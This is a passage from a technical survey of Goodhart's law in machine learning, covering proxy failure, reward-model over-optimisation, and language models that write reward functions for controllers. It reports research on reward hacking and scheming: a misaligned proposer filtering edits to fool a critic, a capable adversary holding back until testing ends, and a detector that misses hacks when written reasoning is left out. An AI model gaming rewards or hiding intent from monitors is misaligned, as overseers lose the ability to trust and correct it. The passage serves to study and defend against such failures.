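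A model based on Campbell's law (the observation that indicators used for decisions attract corruption) shows how little power a misaligned agent needs to exploit a proxy. Suppose the agent proposes edits and wants the objective to become easier to satisfy. Half of all possible edits come with a persuasive explanation, and half make the objective easier, with no correlation between the two properties. The proposer submits only edits that have both properties or neither. Half of its submissions still make the objective easier, the same share as among all possible edits, so an inspector who checked the average would find nothing odd. But if the critic favours persuasive explanations, every edit it accepts for that reason makes the objective easier, compared with half if the proposer had not filtered its submissions.

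Selection can produce a result that looks much the same with no agent involved. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which nothing has a goal or any information about the scorer. A generator has three possible outputs, and it produces the first two 49 per cent of the time each and the third 2 per cent of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores on a spurious feature are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. A reward that puts 60 per cent of its weight on quality and 40 per cent on the spurious feature comes to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output scores highest. Ten random samples include that output 18 per cent of the time and a hundred samples include it 87 per cent of the time, so a program that keeps the best-scoring sample will usually end up with it if the search is large enough.

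Reinforcement learning not only selects among samples but also makes successful tricks more frequent. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studies models that exploit gaps in regulations because doing so raises their reward, even though they weren't instructed to look for gaps. When a critic finds such a policy circumventing its rubric, it can't determine from the output alone whether the policy worked out what the critic rewards or training reinforced a lucky accident. This distinction is even less clear if, as Demski and Garrabrant argue, a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain some options that carry out adversarial strategies.

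Remedies are weakest for this variant. Garrabrant suggests keeping the proxy secret, but expects that to fail against a much more intelligent adversary. The proxy is also hard to keep secret in a training loop, because every reward gives the policy information about the objective.

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) offers a remedy that does not need secrecy. In its model, a statistician fits a prediction rule to honest past data and publishes it, and people then alter their data to get a better prediction. Suppose the rule adds half a point for each unit of some input, and altering the input by an amount a costs a²/2. Each person gains most by adding 0.5, which raises the prediction by 0.25 at a cost of 0.125. The statistician can calculate this in advance and make the predictions accurate again by subtracting 0.25 from each one, although everyone still bears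 the 0.125 cost for no net gain in their prediction.

The correction works because the statistician knows how much effort manipulation takes and because everyone manipulates by the same amount. Hennessy and Goodhart cite a related model in which people differ and no adjustment removes the bias completely. A critic would need to know which kinds of manipulation a language-model policy can use and how much effort each takes, and it usually doesn't.

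### Two objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online post, argues that regressional Goodhart isn't a Goodhart effect. Height was an imperfect guide to basketball ability before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse a guide among very tall people, who still play better the taller they are. The post suggests reserving the name "Goodhart" for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation always implies.

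This is right about the slope, since in the example of the ten edits an extra point of score is worth half a point of true value at every level. But the correlation between score and true value weakens under selection. It is 0.71 across all edits and only 0.38 among the top tenth by score, because those scores cover a narrower range while true values scatter as widely as before around the value each score predicts. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition concerns the relation between proxy and goal, so this change is at least in the direction their definition implies. The post mentions this drop but says the taxonomy probably wasn't about it.

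The objection is right about the history. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others originally discussed. Goodhart's own 2023 paper with Hennessy models people who respond to a published rule, and it assumes clean training data. Still, a designer has good reason to keep the regressional category, whatever its name, because it explains why a critic's log can overstate every success even when each accepted edit is a sensible choice.

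The post also criticizes the term "adversarial" as too broad, since executives who inflate reported earnings may not belong in the same category as a machine that seizes control of its own reward signal. It also describes a navigation agent that learned to walk out of bounds as quickly as possible because ending the episode stopped its losses. That agent was following a badly designed objective, and calling it an adversary would not help anyone fix the penalties.

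Manheim (2018) had already distinguished five failure modes in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*: accidental steering, coordination failures, adversarial misalignment, spoofing or filtering of another agent's inputs, and taking over another agent's goal. Accidental steering can happen without hostility. Suppose two critics adjust the delayed heat pump, and each adds 0.25 to a gain of 0.5 with no information about the other. Either edit alone would raise the error variance in the house from 2.40 to 3.39, which is bad but tolerable. Together they raise the gain to 1, where the error never settles.

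In a reply to the post, Manheim adds that every failure involving several agents works through one of the single-agent mechanisms, with misaligned goals or poor coordination as its cause. This seems the best answer to the complaint. "Regressional", "extremal" and "causal" describe how the proxy stopped tracking the goal, while "adversarial" describes the agent responsible. If a proposer recommends a gain of 0.8 to exploit the simulator's missing delay, the failure is extremal and its cause is adversarial. Adding the delay to the simulator would fix that failure, but the proposer, unlike an innocent critic, would still have a reason to look for another gap.

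### Telling the variants apart

A different test detects each variant. The easiest is to *repeat the trial*. If the winning edit from a batch of ten is tested again under the same conditions, its second score will average 1.09, and the drop from 2.18 is a sign of selected noise. Repetition does not reveal the other faults. At a gain of 0.8, the simulator without the delay will produce an error variance of about 1.04 every time, and another year of logs at a fixed gain will show the same misleading link between effort and error.

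To look for extremal effects, the designers can *widen the conditions* by trying other gains, harsher weather and the real machine, then comparing the results with the predictions. In the delayed house, the error variance exceeds the simulator's figure by 0.68 at a gain of 0.25 and by 1.07 at a gain of 0.5. This growing gap is a warning, and it appears while the measured error is still falling. A change in regime may come without such a warning, so the designers have to run trials under the conditions that the edit will create, preferably on equipment that can survive them.

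Testing for a causal effect requires *intervening* on the suspected variable while leaving its usual causes alone, as the daily coin toss does with λ. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) applies this idea to trained agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm. One agent had trained only in mazes where a sand floor went with a reward on the left and a grass floor with a reward on the right. Another had trained on all four combinations of floor and reward location. Both could solve the familiar mazes, so their success rates there did not show what each relied on. When the experimenters set the floor at random, the second agent still went to the reward, while the first agent's choice depended on the floor.

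The remaining test is to *hide the test*. The designers score the policy on cases that neither it nor the critic has seen, and compare the result with its score on familiar cases. A drop could mean that the policy is responding to the critic, but it could also mean that the policy overfitted the familiar cases. A better comparison keeps the tasks the same and changes only what the policy can learn about being scored. If its behaviour then changes, luck and overfitting are poor explanations. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because Demski and Garrabrant expect a capable adversary to hold back until testing is over.

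The policy's behaviour can also provide evidence of reward hacking. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained small networks to recognise reward hacking in records of agents working at a computer terminal. The network that received only actions did best on hacks where the agent had searched for the checking code, and missed those that looked like ordinary file browsing. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it caught 23 per cent of the hacks, while a network that also received the agents' written reasoning caught 83 per cent. This suggests that much of the evidence of intent is in the written reasoning, which a policy could learn to leave out. The agents in the hacking records were prompted to hack, so the records don't show how often agents hack unprompted.

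The variants often occur together, so one positive result doesn't rule out the others. Repeating trials first makes sense because noise can obscure the results of every other test. Passing the tests early in optimisation doesn't guarantee passing them later. Demski and Garrabrant expect the variants to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial.

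The critic in the original toy example, which has an accurate simulator but no information about wear on the heat pump, would pass all four tests. Repeated trials, trials in rough weather, and random assignment of the old or new λ would all confirm that lowering λ steadies the temperature, and the controller would behave the same way under hidden tests. Gao and colleagues group proxies that omit a relevant feature with the extremal variant, but widening the conditions exposes the omission only if somebody measures the missing feature, which here means opening up the heat pump to check for wear.

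## Why optimising a fixed proxy helps first and harms later

In the first toy example, the true cost fell and then rose because the critic kept changing the objective. A fixed objective can produce the same reversal if training on it continues long enough. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the reversal with geometry and shows what a designer would have to know to stop in time.

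### Behaviour as a point, reward as a direction

For each state s and action a, the *occupancy measure* of a policy is the expected number of times it takes that action in that state, with later steps discounted by γ:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The policy's expected return is the sum of η(s, a) · R(s, a) over all states and actions. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its η(s, a) values. A reward function is then a direction, and the return rises at a constant rate as the point moves in that direction. The possible points form a *convex polytope*, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Its corners are policies that always take the same action in the same state.

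With two states and two actions, the polytope is two-dimensional. Suppose a heater can only be on or off, and day and night alternate regardless of what it does. Ignoring discounting, let x be the share of daytime steps with the heater on, and y the share of night-time steps with it on. Every policy is then a point in a square. At the centre, the heater is on for half of the daytime steps and half of the night-time steps, and at the top right corner it is always on.

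The objective, 2x + y, rewards warmth, especially by day. The household also wants warm days but sleeps better in a cool room, so true quality is 2x − y. The two directions, (2, 1) and (2, −1), are 53 degrees apart. Training starts at the centre, where the objective is 1.5 and true quality is 0.5. It follows the steepest increase in the objective, moving two units right for every unit up, and reaches the right-hand side of the square at (1, 0.75). There the objective has risen to 2.75 and true quality to 1.25, so training has helped.

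The heater now runs all day, and x can't go any higher. Training can raise the objective further only by moving up the side to the corner, where the objective reaches 3 and true quality drops to 1. Heating at night was harmful from the start, but until the policy reached the side, the benefit of warmer days outweighed the harm.

Larger problems have polytopes with many faces. If the route starts inside the polytope and the angle between the goal and the proxy is less than 90 degrees, the goal is certain to improve at first. Each time the route reaches another face, it turns further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy gains less per unit of distance and the risk to the goal grows. The goal doesn't always get worse, though. If the household had valued x + 2y, sliding up the side would have kept improving the goal.

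### How often true reward fell

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the reversal occurs in small simulated worlds: grids, grids with a cliff edge, branching trees, and worlds of up to 512 states with random transitions. In each world they drew two random reward functions, used one as the goal, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies.

The experiments varied the optimisation pressure through a number α. One method added α times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to the reward, so lowering α moved the policy from near-random behaviour towards maximising the reward. The other method chose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the best expected return available after that action. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, true reward was lower at full pressure than at some lower pressure.

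That percentage depends on how Karwowski and colleagues generated the rewards, and it includes drops of any size, so it doesn't estimate how often proxies fail in practice. But these policies had no critic to persuade and no sensor to tamper with, so a reversal can happen without either.

### A stopping rule that needs an angle

Suppose the designers know that the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the goal's direction may be as much as φ + θ away from the movement. Once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, at least one goal within the bound gets worse. This is the same condition as cos φ < sin θ, and the designers can calculate cos φ from the proxy alone, because it determines how much the proxy gains per unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop training before the first step for which

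(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R‖

where distance is measured between occupancy measures and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's direction within the polytope.

On the side of the square, φ is 63 degrees and cos φ is 0.45. With θ at 53 degrees, sin θ is 0.8, so the rule stops training there, which is the best point on the route. If the designers had believed θ was at most 20 degrees, sin θ would have been 0.34, and training would have continued to the corner.

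Karwowski and colleagues generated both reward functions themselves, so they could give the rule a valid bound, and it then prevented every drop. It also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because it stops as soon as continuing would reduce the reward under any goal within the bound. For example, a household that valued x + 2y would also be within 53 degrees of the objective, but the rule would forgo that household's improvement from 2.5 to 3.

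A critic that can't verify its edits has no basis for choosing θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the data behind a learned reward, or from expensive evaluations of the true reward such as expert judgement, but the heater's logs contain neither. If θ is too small, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. The critic could assume only that the angle is below 90 degrees, and the rule would then stop training at the first face. This would be safe if the assumption were true, but the assumption is itself a claim about the goal, which the critic can't verify. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a training method that needs the same bound. It maximises the worst-case true reward by penalising the part of the occupancy measure perpendicular to the proxy, in proportion to tan θ.

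### Over-optimisation curves for reward models

Estimating occupancy measures for large systems takes a lot of computation, so research on language models usually measures how far a policy has moved by its *KL divergence* from the starting policy. This is the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its original probability, averaged over the new policy's outputs. It is zero if the policy has not changed.

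In 2022, Gao and colleagues used KL divergence to chart the rise and fall of true quality. Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and most of these labels served to train smaller proxy reward models. Gao and colleagues then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves they fitted were:

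- best-of-n sampling (drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score): gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, unrelated to the α above. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so this corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The second curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

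Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Under best-of-n sampling, larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. A penalty on KL divergence didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, so it acted much like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

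*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) later found a similar decline in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Their performance deteriorated at high KL divergence, often before the end of the first pass through the data.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The proxy reward rose to about 0.9 in about 50 steps. True reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two, despite a small KL penalty. When Deng and colleagues restricted the updates to directions learned in a short run on clean data, true reward after two passes was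 between 0.51 and 0.53. This is a preliminary result from one model and one task. The method relies on clean examples, which contain information about the goal that the proxy reward lacks.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data, whose effect Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe with a clean formula. In their theoretical model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and the starting policy has no information about these rewards. A policy within a KL divergence of K, using M comparisons between answers, can then improve on the starting policy by at most

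σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, more optimisation can help. Beyond that point the data set the limit, so the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the amount of data affects the gold score, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score rose roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and this explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation across data sizes. This 500-fold increase in data raises √log M by only 40 per cent. The exact form is less certain because log M fitted the smallest proxy about equally well. The tests selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and didn't train a policy.

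The upper limit holds however the comparisons are used, so a critic cannot change it by rewriting the objective from the existing comparisons alone. A new formula for the same data adds no evidence about the goal. The critic may contribute general knowledge from its own training, which the theoretical model leaves out.

### When a penalty on distance fails

In this model, a small KL divergence permits only a small gain because rewards are normally distributed, so extreme values are very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine what happens when extreme values are more common. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a threshold t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

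Suppose a policy changes so that errors above t occur a fraction 1/t of the time, and otherwise behaves as before. The average error rises by about 1 or slightly more, whatever t is. The KL divergence this requires depends on how rare such errors were originally. The table gives it for three distributions: a power law with tail probability 1/t³, an exponential with tail probability e⁻ᵗ, and a standard normal.

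| Threshold t | New frequency of errors above t | KL, power law | KL, exponential | KL, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 | 500 |

With the power law, the policy can gain the same proxy reward at a smaller and smaller KL divergence by producing rarer and larger errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that this holds for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target average proxy reward, some policy reaches the target while staying as close as desired to the starting policy. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the starting policy, which they call *catastrophic Goodhart*. The proof doesn't require error and quality to be independent. It shows that these policies exist, but not that training will find them.

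The reassuring theorem needs more assumptions. Expected quality grows without bound as the KL penalty is relaxed if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, and the proxy reward is continuously distributed. Independence is a strong assumption, and the result can fail if the error only averages zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality is standard normal, and the proxy is exact except for options with quality between −1 and 1, where it has normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. Nearly all the highest scores come from those options, so expected quality never rises above 1, however hard we select.

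Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Getting a model to produce the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors.

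These results imply that independent, light-tailed errors shouldn't produce the falling curves that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably weren't independent, because outputs with large errors also tend to have features that make them worse. A bounded reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, since it leaves no extreme scores to pursue. But a cap can also introduce error, for example if it means a trading program gains nothing from avoiding very large losses.

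### When harder selection remains useful

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, but they study selection instead of a KL penalty. They keep only the options with the highest measured scores and ask whether the measure and the goal are still correlated among those. If the correlation goes to zero, further selection is useless, which they call weak Goodhart. If it becomes negative, further selection is harmful, which they call strong Goodhart. In most of their cases, the goal and the discrepancy are independent.

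When the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top options shrinks very slowly as selection gets harder. It remains substantial until the selected fraction approaches exp(−1/2ε²), where ε is the standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by that of the goal. With ε at 0.25, this is about one option in 3,000. If both follow power laws and the discrepancy has the thinner tail, the correlation approaches 1, so harder selection makes the measure a better guide even though the discrepancy is heavy-tailed.

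If the discrepancy is exponential, the average true value of the selected options plateaus as the threshold for the measure rises. For example, if the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the average discrepancy is 0.1, the average true value stays at 0.90 once the threshold passes 1. An exponential variable is memoryless, meaning its expected excess over any threshold is the same, so even the best options exceed the threshold by no more on average than the others.

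With a power-law discrepancy and the same uniform goal, increasing the selection threshold makes the average true value rise and then fall back towards its value without selection. Options with low true value need a larger discrepancy to pass the threshold, and under a power law, options that need a larger discrepancy tend to overshoot by more when they pass. Among the selected options, the worse ones therefore tend to have the highest scores. If the discrepancy's tail is heavier for worse options, the average true value can fall without limit, even though the measure is unbiased at every level of the goal.

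El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for power-law discrepancies is to select a fraction no smaller than ε. If the measure and goal have a correlation of 0.99, this means keeping at least the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be far too cautious. In one of their examples, where both goal and discrepancy followed power laws, ε was 1/256, but harm began only at about one option in four million. They leave open how to choose a stopping point without measuring the goal, and a critic has the same difficulty with the angle θ.

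A simulation of a recommendation system shows how one wrong constant can produce a large discrepancy between a measure and the goal. The measure was identical to the goal except that its simulated users' tastes shifted too little in response to what they had already consumed. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the highest true score was 56,539. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, even though the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8.

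### What an edit does to the stopping point

Suppose training on 2x + y has stopped at the side of the square, with true quality at 1.25. The critic then changes the objective to x + 2y, and training resumes from the current policy. Moving up the side is now 27 degrees from the objective's direction, so cos φ is 0.89. This is above the rule's threshold, which is still 0.8 because it uses the old bound of 53 degrees, so training continues to the corner and true quality falls to 1. The rule failed because the edit turned the objective by 37 degrees, to 90 degrees from the goal, and the old bound no longer applied.

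The critic can calculate how far an edit turns the objective without access to the goal. The new angle to the goal can't exceed the old angle plus the turn, so adding the turn to the old bound gives a valid new one. Here the new bound is 53 + 37 = 90 degrees, and the rule would have kept the policy where it was. But the bound also grows after a good edit. If the critic had dropped the reward for night-time heating, the true angle would have shrunk to 27 degrees, while the calculated bound would have grown to 80. After a few edits of this size, the bound passes 90 degrees and no longer guarantees even the initial improvement. Only new evidence about the goal, such as an audit, can reduce it again.

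An edit can also change the tail of the error. The comfort term in Demirel and colleagues' heat-pump reward always lies between 0 and 1. If a critic replaced it with one with no upper limit, occasional extreme readings could dominate the average, and a previously adequate KL penalty might no longer be enough.

The over-optimisation curves have the same limitation, because α and β describe one reward model and the peak moves when the model changes. Gao and colleagues worked out what would happen if designers divided a total distance d into k equal rounds and trained a new reward model on fresh human judgements before each one. Assuming that α and β stay constant and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

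d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term, βd log k, is the benefit of the fresh judgements. It grows slowly, since going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. Wang and colleagues report that repeated retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation with diminishing gains. A critic that rewrites the reward between rounds without new judgements can't rely on this benefit. If the designers also measure KL divergence from the latest policy after each edit, the penalty restarts from zero, and the policy can move further from its original behaviour without any new evidence about the goal since the first round.

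## Language models that write reward functions for controllers

The most direct way to test an edited reward function is to train a policy on it and measure how well the policy performs the task. Eureka, a system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues published in 2023, does this in every round. Later systems have kept most of its loop but changed the evaluator.

### The Eureka loop

Cardenoso and Caarls give a clear account of how Eureka works:

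1. A language model reads the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, then writes a batch of reward functions in Python.
2. A reinforcement learning program trains a policy on each one.
3. A *fitness function*, supplied by a person, scores the trained policies.
4. The reward function behind the best policy survives. A program summarises its training in words, including how the value of each reward component changed over time.
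5. The language model reads the summary and writes a new batch.

In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran Eureka as a baseline. The language model wrote 96 reward functions for each task, 16 in the first batch and 16 in each of five rounds of revision. Cardenoso and Caarls report that Eureka's reward functions outperformed those of human experts on most of its original tasks.

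The fitness function verifies each edit. Suppose the task is to make a simulated humanoid run, and fitness is the distance it covers before falling. If the language model removes a penalty for leaning and the robot falls sooner, fitness drops and the loop selects another candidate. The loop can still work when the language model is wrong about why an edit should help, because selection doesn't rely on the model's explanation.

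This protection works only as well as the fitness function measures the intended behavior. A robot that throws itself forward would also score well on distance, and a search through 96 reward functions is more likely to find such a trick than a search through five. The winning score is also partly luck, as it was for the best of ten edits in the regressional example.

### Is a fitness function as hard to write as a reward?

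*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone who can write a good fitness function could arguably write a good reward function just as easily, and calls this a chicken-and-egg dilemma. If this is right, Eureka works only where people have little need for it, because they could write the reward function themselves.

The objection goes too far for many tasks, because checking for success is easier than training a controller to achieve it. One line of code can check whether a robot hand has opened a door. Training on that line alone may fail, since a hand that moves at random almost never opens the door and so almost never receives a reward. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that success rates in general could serve as rewards but are often too sparse to learn from. A language model can help by adding rewards for reaching the handle and turning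 it, and the one-line check is enough to judge the result.

The objection is much stronger for driving, where good behaviour involves many things at once. Hazra and colleagues wrote a fitness function for driving and used it to test policies in a new environment with heavy traffic. A human driver scored 0.75 and completed all 1,000 steps. The policy trained on their best reward function scored 0.68, although its episodes lasted only 135 steps on average. A designer who looked only at the fitness scores would think the policy drove nearly as well as the human.

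### People in place of the formula

REvolve, Hazra and colleagues' system, uses human judgments to score reward functions. GPT-4 wrote these functions for three simulated tasks: driving a car, running as a humanoid, and opening a door with a robot hand. Evaluators watched pairs of 30-to-40-second clips, chose the better clip in each pair, and ticked boxes for aspects of the behaviour they liked or wanted improved. An Elo system, like the one used in chess, turned their choices into fitness scores.

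The program sorts reward functions into groups. A new function joins a group only if it scores at least as well as the group's average. GPT-4 then produces more candidates by changing one component of a successful function or combining components from two. Ten evaluators each judged 20 pairs per generation, for a total of 1,400 comparisons over seven generations.

Hazra and colleagues compared REvolve with a version of Eureka that received the same kind of human feedback. They checked the final policies with hand-written fitness functions that had played no part in the human-guided search, and with a new group of evaluators. REvolve beat Eureka on both measures in all three tasks. For driving, the new evaluators' choices gave REvolve an Elo score of 1,575, Eureka 1,499 and a human driver 1,586. On the usual Elo scale, REvolve's 76-point lead over Eureka means people would prefer its driving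 about 61 per cent of the time.

Hazra and colleagues also ran both systems using the hand-written fitness functions for selection. These automatic versions scored lower on those same functions than the versions guided by people. They suggest that for two of the tasks the automatic feedback was too limited, because it included little beyond the robot's speed or the number of steps it needed, while the human evaluators commented on several aspects of the behaviour. Each experiment used only two random seeds, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

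The new evaluators are a good check against favouritism and luck, but they watched the same kind of clip as the first group. Neither group would penalise a fault that doesn't show in half a minute of video, such as motor wear.

### Successful and failed runs as a test

Sun and colleagues wanted to avoid using human evaluators and training a policy on every candidate reward function. Their system, CARD, uses GPT-4 to write the reward function's code and an ordinary program to evaluate it. In the first round, the program trains a policy and saves some of its runs, each labelled as a success or a failure. Before training on any later version of the reward function, it uses that version to recalculate the rewards for the saved runs. A sensible reward function should give the successes higher rewards than the failures.

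The program compares average reward per step because successful runs tend to be shorter. For example, a robot that finishes the task in 100 steps at 1 point per step collects 100 points, while one that fails after 500 steps at half a point per step collects 250, so comparing totals would rank the failed run higher. The experiments used a passing threshold of 0.8. If an edit fails the test, the program skips training and returns the comparison to GPT-4.

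On 12 simulated manipulation tasks, CARD matched or beat the other automatic methods. It did about as well as expert-written rewards on ten tasks, or better, including three where it surpassed them. It used about 14,000 tokens of language-model text per task, against 663,000 for Eureka. Sun and colleagues measured success rates with five random seeds per task, so these results don't depend on GPT-4's evaluation of its own code.

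CARD needs no fitness function in Eureka's sense, but somebody still has to define success, and the program passes success rates to GPT-4 after each training run. CARD reduces the work by reusing measurements from old runs to test edits, but those runs can't expose every bad edit. If the robot touched the handle in every successful run and in none of the failures, a reward for touching the handle would pass the test. A policy trained on that reward might hold the handle and never open the door. The next training run would reveal the problem, because CARD measures success again whenever it trains.

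Most tasks had reached their best or a comparable result after two rounds of editing. A third round improved some of the harder ones but considerably reduced success on two others, pressing a handle and turning a tap. Sun and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had made unwanted changes to reward functions that were already good. Because they measured success after each round, a designer could go back to the second version, but a critic that couldn't measure success would have no reason to do so.

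### A model that picks the best racing driver

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, went further and had a model judge the trained agents. They wanted an agent that would play the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions and the program trained agents on five of them. GPT-4.1 then compared the agents in pairs, using driving data and video, and the program ranked the agents from these comparisons. One of the researchers watched the top agent and wrote comments for the next round.

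The experiment compared this system with two variants. The first wrote only one reward function per round, so there was no selection, but a person still commented. The second kept the five agents and the automatic ranking but replaced the person's comments with a language model's. Each ran ten times.

In the final test, agents started last in four-lap races against 19 built-in opponents. Ma and colleagues counted an agent as valid only if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy reference agents. GT Sophy is a superhuman agent that experts trained with a carefully designed reward. The researchers added the limit on time off the track because some agents had gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts.

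| System | Valid agents | Agents that placed better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Model ranks five agents, person comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One agent per round, person comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Model ranks five agents, model comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Replacing the person's comments cut the number of valid agents from ten to three. If the two systems were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. Removing the automatic ranking cut the number from ten to eight, which could easily be chance.

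GPT-4.1's rankings were fairly accurate. It agreed with people familiar with the game on 74 per cent of pairs, while the people agreed with each other on 79 per cent. When it had only video, its agreement dropped to 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The rankings may fall short because they only compare agents with each other. If all five agents ram other cars, the best of them still comes first, and the next round starts from its reward function. A person who watches that agent can object to the ramming. The language model that wrote comments in the third variant could object too, but many of the final agents in that variant still exceeded the limits.

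Ma and colleagues also tried to save training time by discarding reward functions that disagreed with earlier rankings. This filter needed about 100 comparisons to become clearly better than guessing, but each run collected at most 40. Similarity to GT Sophy's expert reward would have been no better as a shortcut, since it correlated only weakly (−0.18) with finishing position across the generated reward functions.

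### Metrics that the model writes itself

Cardenoso and Caarls's LEARN-Opt, described earlier, derives its own success metrics, so no person takes part in the evaluation. Unlike Eureka, it does not need the environment's source code.

Cardenoso and Caarls report results comparable to or better than Eureka's on control tasks, and they found that cheap language models could sometimes produce rewards as good as those of larger ones. They also found that the average candidate fails, so the system has to run several times and keep the best result. Choosing that result is therefore very important, but the choice depends on metrics that nobody has checked, and more runs won't reveal a mistake that the metrics share with the rewards.

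RF-Agent (Gao et al.) uses the language model's estimates more cautiously. It arranges reward functions in a tree and repeatedly chooses which one to develop further. Early in a hard task, nearly every policy has a success rate close to zero, so measured results give little guidance. RF-Agent therefore has the language model estimate how likely each reward function is to produce an expert-level policy, and adds that estimate to the measured result. The weight on the estimate shrinks as the search continues. If the estimate is wrong, the search wastes some time on a poor branch, but it still identifies the best reward function by its measured task score.

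### Oracle fitness against self-evaluation

In game design, *PCGRLLM* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2025) directly compares measured fitness with a model's own evaluation. The researchers trained agents to build small dungeon levels that fit a short story. In one story, the player must meet a bat, collect a key and leave through a door. GPT-4o wrote the reward function, an agent trained on it for 50 million steps, and GPT-4o then inspected the resulting levels and named one problem to fix. The cycle ran six times.

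Baek and colleagues used a path-finding program to compute measured fitness, which they call the *oracle*. In two of the four stories, the program traced the player's route and checked which monsters came within two tiles of that route. In the other two, it checked whether the player could reach the key, open the door and get to the treasure. The alternative was *self-evaluation*, in which GPT-4o looked at ten levels and gave a score between 0 and 1.

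GPT-4o wrote the edits, and the evaluator decided which earlier reward function GPT-4o should revise next. *Tree search* picks the highest-scoring one that hasn't already been revised too often. *Graph search* does the same but also shows GPT-4o the two best reward functions found so far, with their scores. A poor evaluator can therefore lead GPT-4o to revise the wrong reward function and, in graph search, can also give it misleading examples.

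| Search | Evaluator | First attempt | After feedback | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Oracle | 0.001 | 0.163 | +0.162 |
| Tree | Self-evaluation | 0.261 | 0.050 | −0.211 |
| Graph | Oracle | 0.053 | 0.142 | +0.090 |
| Graph | Self-evaluation | 0.125 | 0.069 | −0.056 |

The loss of 0.211, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about four fifths of the starting value. Baek and colleagues conclude that inaccurate scores from the language model often led the search in bad directions.

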